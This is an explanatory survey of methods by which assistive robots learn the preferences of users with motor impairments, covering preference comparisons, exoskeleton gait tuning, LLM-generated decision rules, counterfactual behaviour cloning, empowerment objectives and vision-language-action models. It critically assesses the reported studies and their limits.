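$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,\theta\cdot(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))\big)}$$

The robot shows two motions to the woman whose joystick makes her spill 75% of her coffee. One keeps the cup level and spills nothing, and the other spills 75%. When she picks the level one, the probability the robot assigns to her wanting the cup upright rises from 50% to 97.7%, with $\beta = 5$. That probability fell to 7.6% when she demonstrated the task to a robot that assumed she could make any motion.

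Her hand can still affect the answer, since she has to press a button or puff into a straw. If the device records one answer in ten as its opposite and the robot allows for this, its belief rises to 88% instead. A hand that always drifts left does less harm here than in a demonstration, because the robot can swap the sides the two motions appear on. If she keeps choosing the left side regardless of which motion is there, her hand is probably the cause.

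However, each answer to a comparison gives at most one bit of information. For this reason, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls comparisons on their own very inefficient and combines them with demonstrations. That helps people who can demonstrate, but for the woman with the coffee, it would bring back the problem that her demonstration is limited to what she is able to show.

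### Choosing the next question

The robot can make up for some of this inefficiency by choosing its questions well. Suppose it is estimating how much longer she would wait for a route that stays away from her face, and the answer could be anything up to 16 seconds. If it offers her a choice between the direct route and a wide one that takes eight seconds longer, either answer rules out half the range. Four questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to one second. If the wide route in the first question took only one second longer, she would probably choose it, which would rule out only a sixteenth of the range.

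With more features, the possible weights fill a space of many dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair of motions for which the answer should rule out the most volume. They generate these motions instead of picking them from a fixed list, and they prove a limit on how many questions the method needs. In simulated driving, it found the right reward function faster than methods that chose questions passively or did not generate their own. They also tested it with people.

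Because her finger may slip, lowering the probability of the reward functions that don't fit her answer is safer than ruling them out. The robot can then choose the question that should most reduce the entropy of its belief, a criterion called information gain.

Information gain favours motions that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the robot again gives equal probability to the "careful" reward function (clearance) and the "hurried" one (speed). One route scores 1 on clearance and 0 on speed, and the other has the reverse scores. With $\beta = 5$, the user's choice between them gives the robot about 0.94 bits. If the routes differ by only 0.1 on each feature, the user is almost guessing, and her answer gives 0.04 bits. A question is also useless if both reward functions predict the same answer, as when one route is both faster and further from her face.

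### Options that improve as the user answers

The most informative questions can be discouraging to answer. The robot may keep showing users motions they dislike, because bad motions can be as informative as good ones, and users may conclude that it is ignoring their answers. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents CMA-ES-IG, an algorithm designed to prevent this.

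CMA-ES-IG builds on an older search method, CMA-ES, which draws options from a cloud of possible motions. After the user ranks the options, CMA-ES moves the cloud towards the ones she ranked highly. The options get better, but the cloud usually shrinks, so they become hard to tell apart. CMA-ES-IG draws many motions from the cloud and then uses information gain to select a few that differ from one another.

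The user ranks several motions at a time. The robot treats each ranking as a series of choices in which the user repeatedly picks the best remaining motion. It multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get the probability of the ranking. Three motions have six possible orders, so ranking them can give up to 2.6 bits of information.

Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each ranked 30 sets of four motions. Plain information gain learned the users' preferences slightly better than the new algorithm with 8 features, but the new algorithm learned them better with 16 or 32. The methods differed more in the motions the users had to watch. The average reward of those motions stayed near zero throughout under plain information gain but rose under both versions of CMA-ES.

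The researchers then recruited 14 people aged 19 to 32. Each taught a JACO arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small social robot to express three emotions with gestures. They spent five minutes on each task and used a different algorithm for each object or emotion.

| Average rating | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
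| How much the robot adapted (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

The new algorithm's lead was statistically significant in every case except ease of use when compared with information gain. The differences on the two longer scales are less than a point, however, and the ratings measure how the teaching felt, not whether the arm learned to hand over the cup more as people wanted.

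The interface would also need changes for many users of assistive arms. Participants dragged boxes into order on a screen, which is hard with a drifting hand, though someone could give the same ranking by answering a few yes-or-no questions. Each handover lasted nine seconds, so watching a set of three took at least 27 seconds and nobody could finish more than 11 sets in five minutes. Participants in a pilot study asked for a way to return to earlier motions, so the researchers added a box for storing a favourite. The box would suit people who tire easily, since users don't have to remember their favourite.

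### Learning a comfortable walk

A person whose legs are completely paralysed can't demonstrate how she wants to walk, but she can compare two ways of walking if a machine moves her legs. Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton is a motorized frame that moves the wearer's legs and lets them walk without crutches. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had wearers compare gaits and suggest improvements, such as a longer step. The method became too slow as the number of adjustable settings grew. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore developed a version that searches along one line through the possible gaits at a time.

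*Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) describes the trials in detail. Six non-disabled people who had never worn an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits, which varied in six settings. Each person then compared the gait the algorithm predicted they would like best with random ones four times, without knowing which was which. They preferred the predicted gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but one person preferred it in only one of their four.

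The wearer has to walk in every gait she judges, including the bad ones. For another algorithm in the thesis, she therefore also labels each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" means that she feels unsafe or so uncomfortable that she never wants to repeat the gait. The algorithm then avoids gaits that it predicts she would label "very bad".

Two people with complete motor paraplegia tested the whole system. One had more than 300 hours of experience with the Atalante and the other fewer than 30. The gaits were certified for clinical use in Europe and varied in step length, step rate and how far forward or back the wearer's weight was. On one day, each person tried 15 gaits so that the algorithm could map what they liked and disliked. On another day, the algorithm searched for the best gait, which took 15 rounds for one person and 25 for the other. They rested for five minutes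 in every 20 to avoid pressure sores.

After the first session, the two participants seemed to like similar gaits, but the algorithm eventually selected 74 steps a minute as best for one and 80 for the other, with slightly different weight positions. Both labelled their own best gait "good" without knowing that the algorithm had selected it.

This is direct evidence that people can teach a machine a movement they cannot perform, but weak evidence that the machine found the best one. Each person judged the final gait only once, and we don't know whether they would also have called the standard gait "good". The operator also decided when to stop the search.

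The learned function scores every combination of settings, so it serves as a reward function, but only for the gaits in that set. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of statistical learning because this method relies on the wearer's own answers and needs no prior data from other people.

### Ten adults with paralysis judge a kitchen robot

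Two-hour sessions may be reasonable for a gait someone will use every day, but they are too long for each small preference about a robot in the kitchen. Shankar, Ding and Gao's *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* compares three ways for people with paralysis to express such preferences.

The researchers recruited ten adults with an average age of 45 from a disability registry. All had partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms, from causes such as spinal cord injury, stroke or ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves that control movement. On a clinical test of independence, they averaged 48.1 out of 91 for movement and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and thinking. They rated their own comfort with technology at 4.4 out of 5.

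Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal and bringing them to a person in a wheelchair. They then expressed preferences about the robot's speed, announcements and stopping distance. Each person used all three methods, in varying orders.

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
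| Comparisons | Picked the better of two combinations of settings | Stopped at 30 min |
| Comments | Watched the task in stages and said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s |

Complete coverage would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants had made about 41 when the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

Participants rated their workload on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Comments were easier than comparisons on every scale. They were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, and people felt they had performed better with comments. However, average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire. The researchers attribute this to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was exhausted. Without that person, the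 averages for comments were lower, but dropping one person from a group of ten after seeing the results is risky.

The clearest result is that long series of comparisons wear people out. Comments have a smaller advantage over the questionnaire, which was two minutes quicker and also put little burden on participants. Shankar and colleagues prefer comments mainly because someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new task, while people can comment on anything they see.

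### How a comment becomes a decision tree

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned each person's comments into instructions for the robot. It also received a description of the person's abilities and equipment, the stages of the task and the allowed levels of each setting.

The model first takes the role of an occupational therapist. For each stage of the task, it sorts the person's remarks into categories from a standard framework that therapists use, such as bodily abilities, values, surroundings and habits. From these remarks, it writes a default level for a setting, any exceptions and a reason for each. For example, given a remark quoted in the paper, "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe", it might choose a medium stopping distance by default and a large one when the robot approaches from the left, because the person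 feels unsafe there.

The same model then converts these statements into one decision tree per setting. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an instruction. In the example, the robot stops far away if it is approaching from her left, and at a medium distance otherwise. The robot's ordinary control software carries out the instruction within its usual safety limits.

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the system repeats the whole process ten times. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the resulting trees on whether each question tests only one thing, the "yes" and "no" branches are separate, and every path ends in an allowed level. The score doesn't measure whether the trees match the person's wishes. The system uses the highest-scoring set, and sends the trees to a human for review if no set gets a perfect score.

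The researchers added the therapist step because their early attempts to turn comments directly into trees produced serious logical errors. They did not formally test how much each step contributes.

Two experts found all 42 statements the model generated about participants' preferences in the finished trees. The researchers also deliberately damaged trees in 360 ways, and GPT-5.1 scored the damage correctly in 97% of cases. These tests show that the later steps work reliably, but if the model misinterprets a comment in the first step, the error will carry through to the tree.

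Three occupational therapists checked that first step. They found small faults, such as a robot's features listed under the person's surroundings, and wanted the model to plan ahead more based on a diagnosis. They also judged that the final trees reflected what people had said and posed no physical or practical risk. The participants found the chosen speeds, distances and notifications appropriate, understood what the robot would do and were willing to use it.

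The paper supports these judgements with agreement rates of 93.3% for the therapists' ratings of the reasoning, 90.0% for their ratings of the trees and 86.7% for the participants' ratings. These rates show how often ratings fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale. They measure consistency, not satisfaction, since three therapists who all gave the lowest mark would agree perfectly.

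Participants reviewed only the new rules made from their own comments, and nobody saw the robot act on them. Showing each person someone else's rules as well would have revealed whether people recognized their own preferences or would have accepted any sensible rules.

### Would fewer comparisons have been enough?

Shankar and colleagues tested the most tiring form of comparison. Their method treats every pair as a separate question, so it learns nothing about one pair from the answer to another. An active method uses each answer to learn about motions the person hasn't seen. The researchers argue that even active methods are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one.

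They ask about every pair because preferences can be inconsistent. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C, yet C to A. Their example is a person who likes a fast robot better than a slow one and a silent robot better than a talkative one, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. Her preferences can still be consistent, since she might rank fast and talkative first, then slow and silent, then slow and talkative, with fast and silent last. A weighted sum of speed and silence can't represent this order, but adding a feature for "fast and silent" makes it possible without the need to ask about every pair.

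By a rough calculation, an active method might need far fewer questions than the 153 pairs that 18 options make. If a person's preferences are consistent, she can find her favourite with 17 comparisons, because each one eliminates an option. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per comparison, that takes about 12 minutes. If a reward function connects the options so well that each answer rules out half of the remaining ones, five comparisons are enough, which takes less than four minutes.

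But she may want something different in each of the seven situations on the questionnaire. If those wishes are unrelated, identifying them all would take at least 30 comparisons, or 22 minutes, even with perfect questions. Real answers contain mistakes, so the true numbers would be higher. An active method could therefore compete with six minutes of comments if a person's preferences were similar across situations, but probably not otherwise.

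The researchers also did not compare the behaviours that the three methods would produce. They explain that the comparisons were incomplete, and that comments lead to general rules while a questionnaire gives a fixed level for each situation. But every participant completed the questionnaire, so applying the rules from each person's comments to the same seven situations would have shown how often the two methods chose the same level. When they differed, the person could have said which was right.

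The videos made the robot look more capable than it was. It drove and communicated by itself, but a hidden operator controlled its arm and gripper so that it handled objects consistently. A person who accepts a fast robot in the videos might want a slower one after seeing it drop a few plates. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people reacted similarly to videos and to real robots during simple tasks. Reactions to stopping distance may be less similar, since a robot on a screen can't hit the viewer's wheelchair.

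The language model handled small transcription errors caused by mildly slurred speech, but all ten participants could speak or type. A person who can do neither might communicate by blinking or with a single switch. She could take a very long time to produce a comment of 73 words, the average in the study, but she could answer a comparison with one signal. People who find comments least practical may therefore have the greatest need for a short series of well-chosen comparisons.

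### Rules are not a reward function

The decision trees specify which level the robot should use and when. The system does not infer a reward function. Suppose the rules require the robot to stop far away when approaching from the left, but the kitchen is so narrow that it can't deliver the cup from there. With a reward function, the robot could weigh the user's discomfort against her wish for the cup, but the tree only contains the instruction to stop far away.

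A tree also doesn't record how sure the robot should be. Every path has to end in a definite level, so a four-word comment produces instructions as definite as those from a 226-word comment. The language model has to fill in whatever the person didn't mention. A robot that kept a probability distribution over reward functions could detect that its estimate of the person's preferred speed was uncertain, and ask.

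In return, the person can read the rules and object to them, which she can't easily do with a list of weights. Her comments also give reasons, which Shankar and colleagues stress can show whether she wants a slower robot because of how her body moves or because she would feel safer. The drifting hand in the earlier example could not show this difference. But when she gives no reason, the reason in the rules is the model's guess.

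The rules stay the same until someone changes them. The therapists noted that a person might want fewer announcements as she got used to the robot, but the system would not reduce them unless she asked. The researchers plan to let people update the rules with short comments as they go.

### Learning by watching

Even a short comment takes effort, and a robot that lives with someone could instead watch what she does anyway. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, try to learn preferences that last from one task to the next. They split the weights for task $i$ into two parts:

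$$\omega_i = \theta + k_i R_i$$

$\theta$ represents what the person cares about in every task, and $R_i$ is the reward for completing task $i$. The robot knows $R_i$ in advance but has to learn $\theta$ and $k_i$, which is how much the task matters to the person. Suppose a therapist recommends neck exercises on Monday and wrist exercises on Tuesday, and the patient does both standing up. The recommendations explain why the patient exercised her neck and then her wrists, and $\theta$ captures her preference for standing.

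The algorithm searches for small weights under which her behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. The more an alternative differs from what she did, the larger the gap in score should be. This requirement rules out a reward of zero for everything. The algorithm allows some exceptions because people don't always choose what is best for them.

Four healthy people aged 20 to 24 tested the algorithm for a week, with about two sessions a day. A robot showed them advice from a physical therapist and let them choose among 16 exercises meant to prevent strain injuries. Each exercise had a standing version and a seated or lying one. The algorithm learned, for instance, that one person liked to stand and preferred exercises for the back. With data from more sessions, it got better at predicting how long the next would last, although the improvement slowed. The researchers had no independent record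 of what people preferred, so they could test only the algorithm's predictions.

These participants could do every exercise in either position, so their choices were a fair guide to their preferences. A woman who can't stand would choose the seated version every time, and the algorithm would learn the same weights for her as for someone who prefers sitting. Woodworth and colleagues partly intend this, and describe a robot that learns during therapy that a person has difficulty bending, then later fetches things from near the floor while she cooks.

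Mistaking a person's limitations for preferences is a problem when the robot can do something the person can't. Suppose a woman's favourite tea is on a shelf she can't reach, so she always drinks the one on the counter. A robot that learns only by watching would infer that she prefers the tea on the counter and keep bringing it to her, even though it could reach the shelf. It could learn which tea she prefers by showing her both boxes and asking her to pick one.

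## Learning from imperfect demonstrations without inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning doesn't need the features, candidate rewards and user models that reward inference depends on, but it copies the user's mistakes. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey present Counter-BC, a version designed to copy what the user meant to do.

### Letting the robot copy nearby actions

Ordinary cloning trains a policy, $\pi_\theta$, to give a high probability to each action $a$ that the user took in each situation $s$. Here $\theta$ stands for the settings of a neural network, not the weights of a reward. The training minimizes:

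$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

If the user's hand slipped, the network learns the slip. Counter-BC draws a circle of radius $\Delta$ around each demonstrated action and treats every action inside it, $C(s,a)$, as one she may have meant:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)} \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} -\hat\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

The weights $\hat\pi_\theta$ are the policy's own probabilities for the actions in the circle, rescaled to add up to 1. The robot therefore uses its current policy to guess which nearby action she meant, and trains the policy towards that guess. Sagheb and Losey show that the loss splits into two terms:

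$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)} H(\hat\pi_\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy, $H$, is low when the policy puts most of its probability on one action within the circle. The divergence is low when the policy gives little probability to actions outside it. For example, the circle might contain three actions: the user's push, one slightly to its left and one slightly to its right.

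| What the policy does | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her push 90% of the time, otherwise something outside the circle | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The push to the left 90% of the time, otherwise something outside | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Each of the three pushes a third of the time | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Her push 10% of the time, otherwise something outside | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The loss is the same for her actual push and the one to its left, so the choice between them depends on the other demonstrations. A neural network tends to output similar actions in similar situations, so it learns actions that lie inside the circles of many neighbouring demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey call this the simplest explanation of the data.

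They illustrate it with a simulated teacher in a one-dimensional world. The right action is $a = |s| - 0.5$, which makes a V shape plotted against the situation $s$, and the teacher adds a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction. Ordinary cloning followed the errors and learned a more complicated curve. Counter-BC learned simpler curves as the radius grew, but with a large radius the curves also moved away from the teacher's data.

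### Choosing the radius

When the circle's radius is zero, it contains only the demonstrated action, and Counter-BC is ordinary cloning. An infinite radius includes every possible action, so the divergence is always zero and any policy that picks one definite action in each situation minimizes the entropy. The user's actions then no longer matter, and a robot that never moves would fit her demonstrations perfectly.

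Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling the actions so that the largest has size 1, then choosing a radius between 0.2 and 0.5, nearer 0.5 for novices and nearer 0.2 for skilled teachers. They used 0.4 in most of their experiments. As they increased the radius, the robot's performance improved, then declined. They warn that too large a radius can make Counter-BC worse than ordinary behavior cloning.

The designer therefore has to guess how skilled the user is, as when choosing $\beta$ in reward inference. Sagheb and Losey suggest starting with a small radius and increasing it gradually. In a simulation, a score shows when to stop. At home, the user would have to watch the robot after each change and judge whether it had improved. The same radius also applies to all the user's movements, even if her arm is steady and her wrist is not.

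### Twenty students and an air-hockey table

The researchers recruited 20 students at Virginia Tech. Their average age was 24, and three were women. All 20 taught the same three tasks in simulation and then taught a real robot arm. A fourth simulated task, dropping a can into the right bin, used an existing set of 300 demonstrations by six other people. Two of the six were "better" operators, two "okay" and two "worse".

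The researchers compared Counter-BC with ordinary behavior cloning and three variants designed for noisy data. One also uses the previous few situations, and the other two give more weight to consistent or common demonstrations.

| Simulated task | Measure | Gain over ordinary cloning | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | Reward | 10% | 8% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Time balanced | 39% | 38% |
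| Driving round a race track | Distance | 2,370% | 276% |
| Sorting a can | Successful trials | 21% | 11% |

On the race track, where the robot saw only images, Counter-BC got about 25 times as far as ordinary cloning. Its gains on the other tasks were smaller. The researchers also simulated teachers with different kinds of random error. Counter-BC's advantage grew as the errors got larger, but one variant sometimes beat it when the teacher made only occasional mistakes. That variant copies the most common action, which in this case was the right one.

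In the test on a real arm, each student used a joystick to hit a puck across an air-hockey table. They practised for two to five minutes, then recorded two minutes of play, including misses and off-centre hits. The robots trained on random samples of 10 to 160 seconds from everyone's combined play. Across 50 rounds of training and testing per method, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning and the two variants tested ($p < 0.001$ for each), and took less time per hit. Its arm also travelled less per hit than with the other methods, except for one variant that stayed near its starting position and often missed.

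These results show that a robot can improve on clumsy demonstrations without a reward function. But the robots learned from a group of 20 students, each of whom contributed an average of eight seconds to a 160-second sample. The errors of 20 people are more likely to cancel out than those of one person with a weak left side. All the students were also trying to hit the puck, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a robot could learn one person's preferences, such as how she likes her tea served.

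### Why a tilted cup stays tilted

Suppose a user wants to carry a cup without turning her wrist, so the correct wrist movement is 0. In three demonstrations of the same moment, her wrist moves by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Circles of radius 0.4 around these three movements overlap between −0.2 and 0.1. A policy that chooses a movement in that range will hold the cup almost level, although she turned her wrist in every demonstration.

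Now suppose her joystick adds 0.5 to every movement, so the demonstrations are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The circles overlap between 0.3 and 0.6, and the robot learns to tilt the cup. A radius of 0.7 would widen the overlap to between 0 and 0.9, which allows a level cup but gives the robot no reason to prefer one. The network in these experiments spreads its probability in a bell curve, so it would tend towards the middle of the overlap, at 0.45. More demonstrations with the same joystick error would not correct this.

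The simulations didn't test shared errors, because each simulated teacher's errors were as likely to go one way as the other. Jonnavittula and Losey's choice-set algorithm can correct a shared error because it treats alternatives that spill more as motions the user avoided. Counter-BC treats nearby actions as ones the user may have meant, but it can't determine which direction is better.

Counter-BC doesn't need the designer to supply features, a list of goals or a model of how the robot's surroundings respond. The robot also doesn't have to practise, though training takes about five times as long as for ordinary cloning. But like other forms of cloning, Counter-BC gives the robot no reward function to use in a new kitchen. The robot also can't use low confidence as a sign that it should ask for help, because the training pushes it to be confident whether or not the demonstrations justify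 it.

Sagheb and Losey suggest using Counter-BC when carers of varying skill teach a robot the same task. They warn that it works only if the teachers have the same goal. If some want the robot to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it will probably learn only one route. In a care home, the robot could similarly learn one resident's preference and not another's.

### Helping without knowing the goal

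A robot might not need to learn the user's goal if it can make her own actions more effective. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's influence over what happens next. They call this influence "effective empowerment":

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H ; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the user's current action, $a_t^H$, reveals about a future situation, $s^+$. The factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later moments. Suppose she pushes her joystick left or right equally often, but a box blocks the arm on both sides. Her push has no effect, so the mutual information is 0 bits. If the robot moves the box and the two pushes now lead to different places, the mutual information rises to 1 bit. The robot doesn't need to know which place she prefers.

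To estimate this, the algorithm learns to predict future situations with and without knowing the person's action. It rewards the assistant when knowing the action improves the prediction. The assistant then learns by trial and error.

Myers and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person and a long enough horizon, greater effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that every situation is reachable and that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all situations. Real preferences are much less even, since almost everyone wants to avoid certain outcomes, such as spilled tea.

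They tested the method in gridworlds where the assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way, and in Overcooked, a video game about preparing meals in a shared kitchen. In the gridworlds, it did better than earlier methods except on the easiest version. The table gives the average scores in Overcooked.

| Kitchen | Increasing influence | Inferring a reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
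| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference method did no better than chance in two of them and much worse than chance in the third, so this is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place in these games.

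Some user studies have tested related methods. In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), people and an assistant steered a simulated spacecraft together. Participants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) preferred a coding assistant trained on the same principle. But a user can delete a coding assistant's bad suggestion, while a robot arm learning by trial and error near someone's face must make very few errors.

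People don't always want more influence. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who could travel to fewer places on holiday if they had a child. An assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. Similarly, a wheelchair user may want her brakes locked while she moves to a chair, although she could go to more places with them unlocked.

The measure also counts the user's actions whether or not she intended them. A robot that makes the arm respond to every tremor can therefore increase her measured influence while making the cup harder to hold. If she can give only one command, her action carries no information, so the robot has nothing to increase. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise criticizes earlier work on empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they achieve their goals.

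It also objects that this work doesn't balance the interests of several people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. In a small kitchen, the bystander could be the carer. Training the assistant to increase the user's influence reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

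### Do pretrained robots need less teaching?

Another way to ask less of the user is to train the robot on other people's data first. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the grape in the drawer", and produce robot motions. Developers train them on many tasks in advance, so in principle a user could simply say what she wants.

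Song, Fu and colleagues (*Assistron*, 2026) tested this with 17 novices aged 18 to 40, none of them disabled. Participants had to open a drawer, put away a grape and an avocado, and place a pen and a tube of toothpaste in cups. They used a joystick, spoken instructions to a VLA model, or Assistron, which combines the two.

| Method | Average share of the five tasks completed |
|---|---|
| VLA model alone | 13.7% |
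| Assistron | 91.3% |
| Joystick alone | 96.3% |

Assistron lets the VLA model move the arm towards an object, then prompts the user to take over when the gripper is about to close or open. It was slightly slower than the joystick (325 seconds against 306), but participants had to speak or steer for only 56.5% of that time. They found it less tiring, mentally and physically, but trusted it less.

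The people who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron. This is encouraging for less skilled users, though part of the pattern could be luck, because someone who happens to have a bad run with the joystick will probably do better on the next run with any method. Assistron also leaves the most precise part of the task to the user, which may suit a healthy novice better than someone whose hand shakes.

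During these moments, the system combines her joystick command, $u$, with the motions that the VLA model considers likely:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\, p(a)$$

Suppose the model predicts that the gripper will move 0 cm sideways, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the user steers it 6 cm to the left. If the designer assumes the same standard deviation for the user's command, the gripper moves 3 cm to the left. If the designer assumes 4 cm, it moves only 1.2 cm. So the designer again has to guess how accurate the user is, and a low guess keeps the gripper closer to what the model learned from other people. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method can conflict with a user who wants something to which the model assigns a low probability.

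She doesn't have to teach Assistron anything, but its VLA model never changes, so she has to help it with the same cup again tomorrow. The interface in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) requires less movement. Users choose an object by looking at it and an action by imagining a movement, which sensors on the head detect. They succeeded almost every time and reported a low workload, but the robot can't learn from these choices how to perform the action.

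Fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples, can make it more reliable, but someone has to provide the examples. In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) mounted a low-cost arm beside a wheelchair tray and fine-tuned a small VLA model on 50 joystick-style demonstrations for each combination of object and destination. In tests by laboratory members, it completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most failures were missed grasps, and changes in lighting and background affected its success. Fifty demonstrations for each combination are far too many for a user who tires after three, though the manufacturer could supply them for common objects.

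A robot may be able to generate some of the demonstrations itself. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six people compared videos of a model fine-tuned partly on its own demonstrations with videos of one that had learned only from experts. All six preferred the model fine-tuned partly on its own demonstrations in most scenes. The tasks were pushing, pouring and turning objects over, and the raters only watched videos, so this doesn't show that such a robot could learn one user's preferences.

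### Fitting a pretrained robot to one person

A robot that can fetch a cup still has to learn how each user wants it fetched. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 312 simulated tasks to test whether a robot follows a user's preferences, separately from whether it completes the task. The 37 preferences include avoiding an area of the table, turning a mug's handle outwards and using a coaster to protect the surface.

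Current VLA models had trouble following these preferences when the instruction only stated them. The models could learn the preferences through fine-tuning on demonstrations, but the researchers supplied an average of more than 100 computer-generated demonstrations per task. Even then, the models struggled to apply a preference in new settings, combine it with others or handle conflicts between them. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations helped the models keep their general skills, but could weaken what they had learned about movement preferences. A user who wants an arm to keep away from her face has this kind of preference.

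Moorman and colleagues chose a simpler learning method for their study of carers partly because VLA models may need slow fine-tuning to fit a person's preferences. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, try to avoid fine-tuning for each user. They train the robot on demonstrations in different styles, such as wiping a table gently or firmly, and compress the style of each demonstration into a number, $z$. The training makes differences between these numbers proportional to differences between the motions:

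$$|z_i - z_j| \approx k\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j)$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two trajectories at matching moments and $k$ is a constant. The researchers label only the two ends of the scale. When the user says "a bit more firmly than before", a language model chooses a slightly higher number, and the robot changes how hard it wipes.

Robledo and colleagues tested this on a simulated wiping task (30 demonstrations at five heights) and on a real robot arm folding a T-shirt (15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness). They report that it matched the intended style more precisely than models that take the instruction directly, and needed fewer labels. The user only has to speak, and can ask for degrees that are hard to put into a rule. But the scale covers only styles that somebody has demonstrated. It also treats a centimetre near her face the same as a centimetre above an empty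 table, because $d$ doesn't measure which differences matter to her.

Some preferences are hard to describe even roughly. If four white mugs are on the shelf and one is the user's, "my mug" doesn't identify which one the robot should take. *Bring My Cup!* (2025) personalizes vision-language-action (VLA) models with visual prompts, which could help in such cases.

Fitting a robot to each user separately may also be impractical for the manufacturer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes grouping similar users and learning a small number of policies from simple feedback. Each person can then give less feedback, because the robot also learns from others in her group. This works well for people with common preferences, but a user with an unusual combination of needs would get the policy of the nearest group. If her feedback is sparse and noisy, the robot may also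 put her in the wrong group.
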